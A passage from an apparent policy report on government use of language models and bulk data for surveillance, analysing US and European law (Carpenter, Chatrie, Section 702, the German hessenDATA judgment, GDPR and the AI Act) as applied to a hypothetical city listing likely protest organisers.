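Both rulings are evidence that a determined government can be restrained. But in each case the department had to ask somebody for the records, and that person could refuse and go to court. If it had already held the governor's messages, or could have bought a record of his movements, he would have had no subpoena to challenge. The Minnesota unions were closer to that situation. The public learned how much of their financial information DHS had gathered only because a lawyer for one of the people charged filed a motion.

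The fear that officials will use a language model to find compromising material on a judge or a reporter is still based on older abuses, such as the FBI's tapes of Martin Luther King, and on what the models can do. The fear is reasonable. Errors that make a model a poor judge of a million residents matter much less when an official wants leads on one rival, because the official can check a damaging passage by reading the original.

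An incumbent could also gain an advantage over groups that register voters or monitor elections. Jindia and Benavidez (2026) write in *Enemies of the State*, a report for the advocacy group Free Press, that DHS officials have investigated more than 150 non-profit organisations in the name of election integrity. The total does not distinguish brief checks from long inquiries, so an adviser should ask DHS for the list of organisations and the grounds for investigating each.

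### The security case

The strongest official argument for bulk collection is that it preserves records investigators may need later. If police identify a bomber today and need to know whom he called last year, no warrant can recover records that nobody kept. The National Research Council's 2015 study concluded that no software technique could fully replace bulk collection for this purpose, though it took no position on whether the benefit justified the intrusion.

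Britain commissioned perhaps the most thorough public test of the claim. In his *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined some 60 case studies with a small team cleared to see secret material. He found a proven operational case for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring communications data in bulk and holding bulk personal datasets. Other methods could sometimes have produced the same result, but they were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. In Minnesota, for example, someone in a church meeting might well find an undercover agent in the next seat more intrusive than a search of phone records.

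American evidence on the value of surveillance for counterterrorism is mixed. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that surveillance under Section 702 had helped to uncover terrorist plots, and that over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it. The same board studied the NSA's more indiscriminate bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had defended both programmes as vital, which is a good reason to ask for specific cases when they make such claims.

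None of this evidence covers a model that scans everyone's records and picks out suspects. Anderson and the American board mostly assessed searches that began with a lead, such as a phone number. Their findings support keeping some records so that investigators can go back to them, but justifying a search of the whole database for people likely to organise a protest would require separate evidence.

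A different defence is that elected governments, rather than privacy officers or philosophers, should decide how much surveillance a country accepts. This argument has considerable merit. Parliament debated Anderson's findings before passing the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. The US Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, and had earlier reformed and then ended the bulk phone records programme. Legislators who know what a programme does can decide to keep it or to end it.

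The argument that a vote justifies surveillance is weaker when voters do not know about the surveillance. Most members of Congress and the public learned the scale of the phone records programme from Snowden. A vote is also a poor justification for surveillance of the opposition, because an elected majority gets its authority partly from the chance that the losing side can organise and win next time. A council that voted to identify protest organisers, for example, would be using its mandate against the people most likely to unseat it.

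The Pentagon's chief technology officer has defended the department's AI contracts by saying that further limits are unnecessary because law and department policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Defending Rights & Dissent (2026), a civil liberties group, disagrees in the case of the FBI, arguing that the bureau's own rules let agents monitor speech and protest that the Constitution protects. The cases above support part of each position. Rules forbade the donor search, and the Justice Department discovered it, but only after it had happened. The public heard of it more than a year after the court had written its opinion.

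The city council could use Anderson's method by asking the police for specific past cases in which a list of likely organisers would have prevented violence, and then asking what else would have prevented it. If the police are worried about a particular group that has planned attacks, they can name the group and take their evidence to a judge. That would cover the real threats without searching a million people's movements.

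## Applying United States law

US law regulates how an agency obtains data much more than what the agency infers from it. Police who take evidence about a violent group to a judge follow the procedure that the law regulates most closely. If they instead bought records of a million people's movements from a data broker, federal law would place few limits on them, although the records would reveal far more.

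For each entry in the privacy officer's inventory, a lawyer should therefore find out whether the government compelled someone to hand over the data, bought it, or gathered it as foreign intelligence. The lawyer can then look for rules on the analysis itself.

### Data that a company must hand over

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will find such evidence. The warrant must also describe what the police may search. These rules apply only if what the police do counts as a "search". Since 1967 the Supreme Court has also counted intrusions on a reasonable expectation of privacy as searches, even if no officer enters anyone's property.

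For a long time, information that people gave to companies fell outside this protection. In 1976 the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 it held the same about the phone numbers a person dials. It reasoned that customers had voluntarily given the information to a company and taken the risk that the company would pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it without limit, it would leave most of what people now store with technology companies unprotected.

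In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused by five votes to four to extend the doctrine to phone location records. Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over a week of records showing which masts a suspect's phone had used. The majority held that this was a search because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, and the records let police reconstruct anyone's past movements, including those of people nobody suspected at the time. It also reasoned that people don't share this information in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates the records just by working. The Court did not decide whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of data.

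On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that police carried out a search when they obtained location data from Google about phones near a robbery. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to search Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google supplied records without names for 19 users, then longer records for nine of them, and finally the names of three. Prosecutors charged one of the three, Okello Chatrie, with the robbery. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result for different reasons.

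The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count. Kagan replied that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that police could use the same records to see who attended a political rally. She added that choosing the most useful two hours from a record of everything is convenient for the police and does not limit them.

The government also argued that users had volunteered the data, since Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and that the prompts did not mention how often it would record their location or that the government might get the records. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so the government's test would also threaten the protection of emails and photographs.

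Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that people who accept Google's terms take the same risk as bank customers, and that two hours of location data from around a credit union is not comparable to a week of someone's movements. He also thought that legislatures should have the main responsibility for regulating new investigative methods. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of this argument. Alito noted that Google can no longer answer this kind of warrant, because in July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' phones. That limits the ruling's effect on Google, but the majority's reasoning also covers location records that other companies hold.

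The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to a lower court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held it invalid. She pointed out that the officers had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed their request only because Google insisted.

Whether such warrants are valid matters a great deal for mass analysis, because the police had to search many innocent people's records to find one robber. A warrant covering a million people's movements for a month would be much harder to justify. The police would have to show why they expected to find evidence of a crime, and organising a protest is not a crime.

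### Data that the government buys

According to Just Security, agencies hold that *Carpenter* requires a warrant only when the government compels a company to produce records, not when the company sells them. *Chatrie* does not reject this position. Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, and the Court's opinion does not discuss purchases. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the decision as "narrow and incremental" and about compelled production. Agencies can also argue that police should not have to ignore data that any advertiser can buy. Senator Cotton's comparison with rubbish left on the kerb draws on a 1988 case in which the Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in such rubbish.

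The counter-argument is that most of the reasoning in *Chatrie* does not concern compulsion. The Court relied on how much location records reveal and on its finding that users do not really share them. Kagan wrote that people do not give up information that "can be freely passed on to the government" just by using their phones normally. If so, it is hard to see why paying the company should make a difference.

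In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, compares government purchases of personal data to police without a search warrant paying a landlord for a spare key to enter a flat. The analogy is apt in that a landlord cannot give up a tenant's rights, whether or not he is paid. But the flat is plainly the tenant's home, whereas a broker sells copies of records that it regards as its own, and some users will have accepted terms that allow the sale. The law firm ZwillGen notes that *Chatrie* does not settle when someone has "truly shared" location data or what kind of consent that takes. A lawsuit over purchased data might therefore depend on what each app told its users.

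The terms also matter under Gorsuch's opinion. He would drop the reasonable-expectations test and ask whether the government searched a person's own "papers" or "effects". He concluded that the location data was Chatrie's property, because Google called it the user's information, let him edit and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised disclosure. Gorsuch did not discuss sales to the government. By his reasoning, though, an app that sold data in breach of such a promise might be selling its users' property. Users would have a weaker claim if the app's terms openly allowed sales.

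Baltimore's police collected data without compelling anyone to hand it over, by hiring a company to fly planes that photographed most of the city in daylight. Analysts could then track people, who appeared as dots, from crime scenes. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held, by eight votes to seven, that using the data was a search, partly because police could combine the images with other information to identify the dots. The ruling makes it harder for the hypothetical city to defend itself by saying that its file contains no names or that it forced nobody to provide data. But the company was working for the police, whereas a broker gathers data for its own business, so another court could treat a purchase differently.

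Some weaker rules already apply to purchases. Federal agencies must generally assess the privacy effects of new technology that collects or processes identifiable information. In 2023 the DHS inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought and used phone location data without completing the required assessments. Agencies must explain their practices in these assessments, but they do not need a judge's approval.

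The 2024 Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information also applies to US intelligence agencies. It gives extra protection to "sensitive" data, but what counts as sensitive depends on how each agency interprets the framework's tests. Besides the "substantial volume" test that complicated the inventory, a dataset can qualify if it contains more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data on Americans' activities that establishes a pattern of life over an extended period. The framework does not list phone location data as sensitive in itself, although the Supreme Court has twice held that the government needs a warrant to compel its disclosure.

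An agency that classifies a dataset as sensitive must then choose safeguards, such as restricting access, requiring written justification for searches, or deleting Americans' details. According to Just Security, agencies decide which are necessary, and the framework does not address how language models affect these safeguards. It also does not bind ICE or CBP, which are not intelligence agencies, or city police.

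### The rule against selling data to China

The US government restricts sales of the same data much more tightly when the buyer is a foreign adversary. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars American companies from selling large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The threshold is 1,000 devices for precise location data and 10,000 people for health or financial data. Contracts to sell such data to other foreign buyers must forbid those buyers to resell it to the six countries.

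The rule carries out Executive Order 14117, which President Biden signed in February 2024 out of concern that hostile governments could use AI to analyse bulk data for spying and influence operations. It applies even if a company has removed names or encrypted the data, so the Justice Department does not accept that removing names makes a file safe when China is the buyer. The hypothetical city's file covers 1,000 times as many phones as the rule's threshold, but the city may buy it because the rule restricts only certain foreign buyers. The rule also exempts the US government's own official business.

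There is a reasonable case for treating the two kinds of buyer differently. China's intelligence services do not answer to American courts or voters, and might use the data to find soldiers or blackmail officials. But this argument does not show that the data is harmless, and it is only as strong as the restraints on the American buyer.

A 2024 settlement contains a similar exception. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, barred the broker Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, but allowed exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

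### Foreign intelligence under Section 702

The main dispute over Section 702 is about searching the collected communications for information about Americans. When Congress renewed the law in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into the statute. Agents need permission from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for information about an American, and searches about politicians or journalists need approval from the bureau's leadership. The law also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. All these approvals come from within the FBI, so no judge reviews the search beforehand.

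The FBI searched for 119,383 Americans' identifiers in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2025 figure is 94 percent lower than the 2022 figure. Supporters of the programme can take this fall as a sign that internal rules work. Critics can reply that it makes a warrant requirement more practical, because judges would have far fewer applications to consider.

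In April 2024, the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement on a 212-212 tie. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had told senators that the requirement would amount to a ban in practice, because agents often could not show probable cause early in an investigation or could not get a warrant in time. This objection is serious when someone is held hostage or hackers are attacking a company, but exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent would meet much of it. The objection is strongest when agents have only weak evidence that an American is working for a foreign government.

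The dispute led to a lapse in 2026. In April the House passed a three-year renewal without a warrant rule, which civil liberties groups condemned, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). Congress then passed only a 45-day extension. Senator Wyden backed it after Senators Cotton and Mark Warner agreed to join him in seeking the release of a classified surveillance court opinion of 17 March, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The law expired on 12 June, partly because of a separate dispute over an intelligence nomination, according to Just Security.

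Collection continued because the surveillance court approves the programme through year-long certifications, and the law lets each one remain in force until it expires. Providers must still hand over data until then. The court approved the latest certification in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it expires on 17 March 2027. The government had not published the court's order by early December.

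After the November elections, supporters of the programme tried to renew it before the new Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Sledge reported that Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats, were pushing for a vote in the outgoing Congress. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger American lives. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. This figure is good evidence that the programme is useful, but it does not measure how much would be lost if agents needed a warrant to search the data for Americans.

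Dozens of House members from both parties asked for a separate vote on renewing warrantless surveillance powers, so that Congress could consider privacy reforms, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance*, put their number at 46. As of 9 December, when he wrote, Congress had not decided. Its leaders were considering one large package of defence, farm and government funding bills, and the White House wanted the renewal included.

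Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Ball that even a short renewal would let the government keep collecting data after the law expired. If Congress revived the law for six months, the government could get a new one-year certification on the last day and collect data for about 18 months in all. A one-year renewal could likewise allow two years of collection. The new Congress could take up reform in the meantime, but Ball points out that congressional leaders rarely allow votes on surveillance reform unless a power is about to expire.

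The proposed warrant rules would protect only Americans, so agencies could still search the database for a foreigner's messages without a judge's approval.

### Foreign intelligence under Executive Order 12333

Section 702 covers collection with the help of American companies. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the collection that agencies carry out abroad by other means. Its rules let agencies collect without naming a target "when necessary due to technical or operational considerations". The NSA recorded calls in the Bahamas in bulk, and the CIA has run bulk programmes that picked up Americans' financial records.

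The executive branch writes these rules and supervises itself. According to Just Security, the FBI needs only a "valid purpose" that complies with the law to search this data for information about Americans, while searches under Section 702 must meet specific conditions. The order also does not expire, so Congress has no regular occasion to review it.

Classifying a group as foreign can also affect domestic politics. The Trump administration has designated some foreign groups as terrorist organisations, including Palestinian non-profits and alleged antifa affiliates in Europe. An American organisation with a slight connection to one of them could then become a subject of foreign intelligence work. The government still may not target Americans under Section 702, but an agent could more easily argue that a search for an American will produce foreign intelligence.

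### Rules on merging and analysing files

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main US law on how federal agencies use personal records. It protects citizens and permanent residents, and covers only records that an agency retrieves by name or another identifier. An agency generally may not disclose such a record without the person's consent. But it can publish a notice declaring a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, and then disclose the record for that use. Because of this exception, the law only weakly limits the use of data for new purposes.

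One provision is closer to the hypothetical city's plan. Federal agencies may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech and protest, unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record is relevant to authorised law enforcement. This rule would cover a federal list of likely protest organisers unless the agency could tie the list to a genuine investigation. However, the law does not directly prohibit an agency from using a model to infer someone's politics if the agency keeps no record of the result.

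The Act is also hard to enforce. It allows damages only for an intentional or wilful violation that cost the person money, and it lets courts order agencies to stop in only a few situations. Plaintiffs therefore often rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can block a decision that is unlawful or poorly explained.

Lawsuits over merged files have had mixed results.

- **Social Security.** In 2025 a federal judge limited access to Social Security records by the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting team. In June of that year the Supreme Court let the team have access while the case continued.
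- **Medicaid.** In August 2025 a judge stopped DHS from using Medicaid data from 20 states for immigration enforcement, largely because the agencies had not properly explained their change of policy. After they adopted a new policy, he allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, but not other medical records.
- **Tax.** In November 2025 a judge blocked the IRS from sharing taxpayers' addresses with ICE, after the IRS had already disclosed about 47,000. She found that the sharing probably broke the tax code's strict confidentiality rules.

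The tax case also shows that some tax data did reach ICE, a point the inventory had to leave open. Courts have been most willing to act where Congress protected one kind of record or an agency skipped a procedure. An agency can fix a poor explanation by writing a better one, but a better explanation does not exempt it from the tax code. A legislator who wants to prevent merging should therefore name the records and the forbidden uses in a statute. The ruling against the Justice Department's collection of states' voter data also suggests that courts can restrain merging, but it did not create a general rule against it.

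Federal rules on AI have become looser. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. President Trump rescinded both on 5 June 2026 and issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to Just Security, the new memorandum requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. Just Security also criticized the Biden rules for leaving too much to agencies' discretion. But the Biden ban on profiling people for their political activity addressed the use of AI directly and would have covered a federal version of the city's plan.

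A replacement framework on AI governance and safeguards was due in September 2026. It is unclear whether the administration met that deadline, so a legislator's adviser should ask the White House for the framework and check whether it restores the ban.

People who suspect they are on a list also have trouble getting into court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), activists sued over the Army's files on civilians. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that they could not sue just because the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking, and that they needed to show a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. The unions suing over the monitoring of visa holders can point to arrests and revoked visas, but someone on a secret list usually has no comparable evidence.

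### Proposed federal laws and state laws

Several bills and state laws would close part of the purchase gap.

| Measure | What it restricts | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Buying certain sensitive data that an agency would need a warrant to compel | Passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it |
| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Such purchases, and searches for Americans in foreign intelligence data | Pending in Congress |
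| Montana's 2025 law | Purchases by state and local agencies | In force |
| Maryland's and Oregon's laws | Companies' sales of precise location data to anyone | In force |

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act aims to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a judge's permission to get. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199. The Biden White House opposed it, arguing that its exceptions were unworkable and that foreign adversaries and private companies would remain free to buy the same data. The Justice Department's 2025 rule has since weakened the argument about adversaries. The argument about private companies still holds, since an insurer could buy a location file that the FBI could not. However, the government's power to arrest people is a good reason to limit it more strictly.

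Police also argue that location data has helped solve crimes quickly. Under a ban on purchases, they could still apply for a warrant, which would be enough when they are investigating a crime with a known time and place. The ban would mainly stop them from browsing records without a specific crime in mind. It could also slow a search for a missing person, where there may be no evidence of a crime, so a bill needs a workable exception for emergencies.

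The Government Surveillance Reform Act is broader. It would limit data purchases and require a warrant to search foreign intelligence data for information about Americans, so an agency could not avoid the rule on one source by using the other. That breadth also gives intelligence officials more to oppose. The Brennan Center supports the bill, but Just Security argues that Congress must also address language models directly, because a warrant requirement for search terms may not cover an open-ended question put to a model.

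States can pass their own privacy laws while Congress does not. Montana bars its state and local agencies from buying data such as phone locations and the contents of messages without legal process such as a warrant. The law cannot bind the FBI or ICE, and a local police force might still get the data from a federal partner. Federal agencies can also get data collected within a state, as Illinois found when Flock gave CBP access to cameras there.

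Maryland and Oregon restrict the seller instead. If companies cannot legally sell precise location data, brokers should have less of it to offer to any buyer, including a federal agency. But these laws also affect uses that many people accept, such as measuring traffic, unless companies can supply totals that do not track individual phones. The laws also depend on brokers obeying them, and a buyer may not be able to tell how a file from another state was put together.

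### The hypothetical city under these rules

Whether the city may buy its location file depends first on where the city is. In Montana, the police could not buy the file without legal process. No federal statute clearly forbids the purchase, and in a state without a law like Montana's, the city's lawyer could cite the federal agencies' view that *Carpenter* does not apply. The lawyer should also warn the council that a court may reject that view, especially in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, where the Baltimore decision is binding. The city's legal position would be much weaker if it demanded the same file from a phone company without a warrant, since *Chatrie* clearly covers such demands.

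Federal privacy law would offer residents little help. The Privacy Act's limits on keeping and disclosing records apply to federal agencies, not to cities, as did the withdrawn AI framework. The rule on sales to China would matter only if the city passed the data to a restricted foreign buyer, such as a Chinese contractor. Reading public posts is generally not a search, although a court that followed the Baltimore decision might ask what the city could learn by combining the posts with movement data.

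The First Amendment is a better basis for a challenge, because the city wants the list to find people who organise protests. If police visited a woman because she was on it, she could sue the city for retaliating against lawful speech. Until then, *Laird* would probably bar her from suing, even if she had heard about the list and stopped organising because of it.

A lawyer could therefore truthfully advise the council that the purchase is probably lawful in many states, that the law is unsettled, and that it may be impossible to challenge the list until the police use it. The council could act without waiting for Congress or the courts. Seattle and Oakland require their councils to approve new surveillance technology, and the city could adopt a similar ordinance that also covers purchased data.

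## Applying European law

European rules cover what a government may infer from data it already holds, whereas the city's lawyer found few such rules in the United States. Under European law, a government needs a separate justification for analysing personal data it has collected, even if no official opens most of the records. The rules are weakest where a legislature has authorised analysis in broad terms and where a government invokes national security.

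### The German judgment on police software

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham platform, which its police ran under the name hessenDATA. The platform automatically took in data from three police databases. It also used phone records, including lists of phones that had connected to particular masts, and data from seized phones. Hesse passed a law for the platform in 2018, arguing that separate police systems had let clues go unnoticed, notably during a series of murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU. By December 2022, 2,099 people had access to the platform and police were using it in about 14,000 cases a year, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023).

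Hamburg passed a nearly identical law. Eleven people challenged the two laws, and on 16 February 2023 the court ruled that the main power in each was unconstitutional. Hamburg's police had never used theirs, so the challengers there did not need to show that anyone had analysed their data. In the United States, *Laird v. Tatum* would probably have barred their case for lack of standing.

The court first considered why police had collected the data. An authority may generally use its own data as a lead for the same task, to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would allow police to collect the data again, by comparably intrusive means, for that purpose. Police who tapped a phone to find a kidnapper could not reuse the recordings to catch a shoplifter. Data from another authority always counts as reused for a new purpose, so police must label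 records with their origin.

The court then held that this test may not be enough. Purpose limitation dates from a time when people reviewed records by hand, which limited what they could learn. Software removes that limit and can build profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships. The court therefore treated automated analysis as a separate interference with "informational self-determination", the constitutional right to a say in how others use one's personal data. This interference affects everyone whose data the software processes, so in Germany even the roughly 990,000 residents whose histories the city's model processes without singling them out would have a legal complaint.

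The state can still justify the interference. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the justification required depends on how much the law allows the software to do.

| What the law allows | What police need before they start |
|---|---|
| Wide data and powerful methods, such as profiling people | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
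| Less intrusive analysis | An identifiable danger of crimes of considerable weight, or weaker grounds if the most important interests are at stake |
| Nothing that police could not realistically have found by hand, more slowly | Compliance with purpose limitation may be enough |

An "identifiable danger" means, roughly, that facts already point to a particular kind of harm and to the people likely to cause it. The analysis is more intrusive if it covers bystanders, searches without a specific question, makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate, or reaches conclusions that are hard to retrace.

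Both laws failed because they allowed almost any data and any method to be used on weak grounds. They would have permitted self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person is. The governments could not defend the laws by saying that such technology was not yet available, because the court judged the laws by what they allowed. Legislators elsewhere would do well to judge their own laws the same way. Language models have since made open-ended searches of police files easy, so a law that depended on the limits of 2022 software would now permit far more than its drafters expected.

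The judgment dealt only with analysis as a precaution against future crimes, which accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 yearly cases. The challengers had not properly contested the power to analyse data to avert a danger, so the court left that power in place. For the same reason, it did not decide whether the procedural safeguards were adequate for AI.

### Palantir and the new police laws

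The court declared Hamburg's power void but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023, provided officers explained each use in writing and excluded data from the most intrusive measures, such as phone taps. Hesse then passed a revised law. Bavaria's interior minister read the judgment as confirming that automated analysis is possible in principle, and promised a legal basis for his state's own system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

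The federal government now wants similar powers. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, describes bills that would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. She argues that the bills do not stop officers from searching all the data to find one small piece of it. A separate draft would add automated analysis and biometric searches to the code of criminal procedure. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, objects that the draft's thresholds are too low and that investigators would not need a judge's approval.

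Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, extends the court's reasoning. Police merge records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool before they run any search. He considers the pool itself a serious interference, and unconstitutional because the laws set no storage limits. The court has not gone that far. If it did, legislators would have to decide which records enter the pool and when they leave it, as well as who may search it.

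Much of the public argument is about the supplier. Hesse's Palantir licence is due to expire in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Joswig (2026), in *Dobrindt hält Thiel die Tür auf*, reports that the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has kept Palantir open as an option although security experts advise against it. Kelber (2026), a former federal data protection commissioner, warns in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* that such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. He wants open systems that outsiders can check and that are subject only to European law.

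Using a European supplier would address the second shift but not the first, because German software that merged the same files under the same law would raise the same constitutional problem.

### Data protection rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies in the EU. A separate 2016 directive covers police and prosecutors when they deal with crime or threats to public security. Each country had to write the directive into its own law, so details vary.

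The GDPR's purpose limitation rule bars organisations from reusing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. A legislature can override this for aims such as preventing crime, if the measure is necessary and proportionate. The police directive also lets police reuse data collected for one crime-related purpose for another, if a law allows it and the new use is necessary and proportionate. The protection therefore depends on national statutes and the courts that review them.

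**Inferred sensitive data.** Both laws give extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian law requiring online publication of officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court held that this made the information sensitive. In a 2023 case against Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company's profile of its users' politics is therefore protected even if the company inferred their views and some of the inferences are wrong.

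The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In 2024 it held that a man who mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Facebook to use other data about his orientation.

**Automated decisions.** With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by having someone else act on a list it produces.

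**Extra duties for police.** The directive allows police to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data. Police must as far as possible separate suspects from victims and witnesses, and facts from personal assessments. A model's inference that someone organises protests, for example, should not be recorded as fact. Police must also log when they consult or combine records.

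### Whether records without names count

These rules apply only to personal data, so a buyer whom a seller has persuaded that a file is anonymous will think none of them apply. The GDPR counts data as personal if someone is reasonably likely to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and available technology. More data therefore counts as personal as identification gets cheaper. Thees and colleagues argue that their AI system, which identified some phone owners by name for a few dollars each, strengthens the case that location traces are personal data.

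Zaman and Garimella found that redacted ChatGPT histories reveal gender and country. This is weaker support, because inferring both does not identify anyone when a million people can share them. The finding matters more when the company already knows whose account it is, because the inference is then personal data about a known person.

The same file may be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, but this is disputed. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names is not always personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) that organisations handling the same dataset could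 reach different conclusions about whether it was personal.

The member states dropped the proposed change to the definition from their drafts. In October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing wording and adds rules on replacing names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so the definition has not changed. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the member states' version would still weaken people's protection, because it opens large loopholes for AI companies in other parts of the GDPR.

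The Commission's wording would probably have helped data brokers more than the city. The city could identify many phone owners from its own records, so the file would remain personal data for the city. A broker with no such records could more easily claim that its file was anonymous.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. In policing, it bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also bans inferring people's politics or religion from biometric data such as their faces, but not from their messages or movements.

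High-risk uses include profiling people while detecting or investigating crimes, and predicting offences when the prediction does not rest solely on profiling. According to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026), police analysis tools regularly fall into this class. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

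Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Date | What applies in policing |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for new high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

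A system counts as older if the same type and model went on the market before December 2027 and its design has not changed significantly since. A police force could therefore buy a copy in 2028 and still have until 2030 to comply. The GDPR and the police directive apply in the meantime.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for the military, defence or national security. If an intelligence agency shared a platform with ordinary police, the Act would apply to the police work done on it.

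### Analysing everyone's communications

A French law let the government order phone companies to run automated checks on all their customers' traffic and location data to detect terrorist threats. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU Court of Justice held that a country may do this only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. A court or independent body must be able to review the decision, and a person must re-examine each match. EU law applied even though the programme served national security, because the government was ordering companies to process the data.

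In 2022 the same court considered an EU scheme for screening air passengers. It held that the criteria must be fixed in advance, which rules out self-learning systems that change them without human review, even if staff check the people flagged. It noted that staff checks had rejected at least five of every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019.

The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries including the UK, has been more permissive about interception by intelligence agencies. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), it held that bulk interception can be compatible with the right to private life if safeguards cover the whole process. It described four stages:

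1. The agency intercepts communications and stores them for a first period.
2. Software applies search terms to them.
3. Analysts examine the results.
4. The agency keeps and uses what it found, and may share it.

The court considered the intrusion greater at each stage. It found that Britain's former regime broke the rules for three reasons. A minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person did not need prior internal approval.

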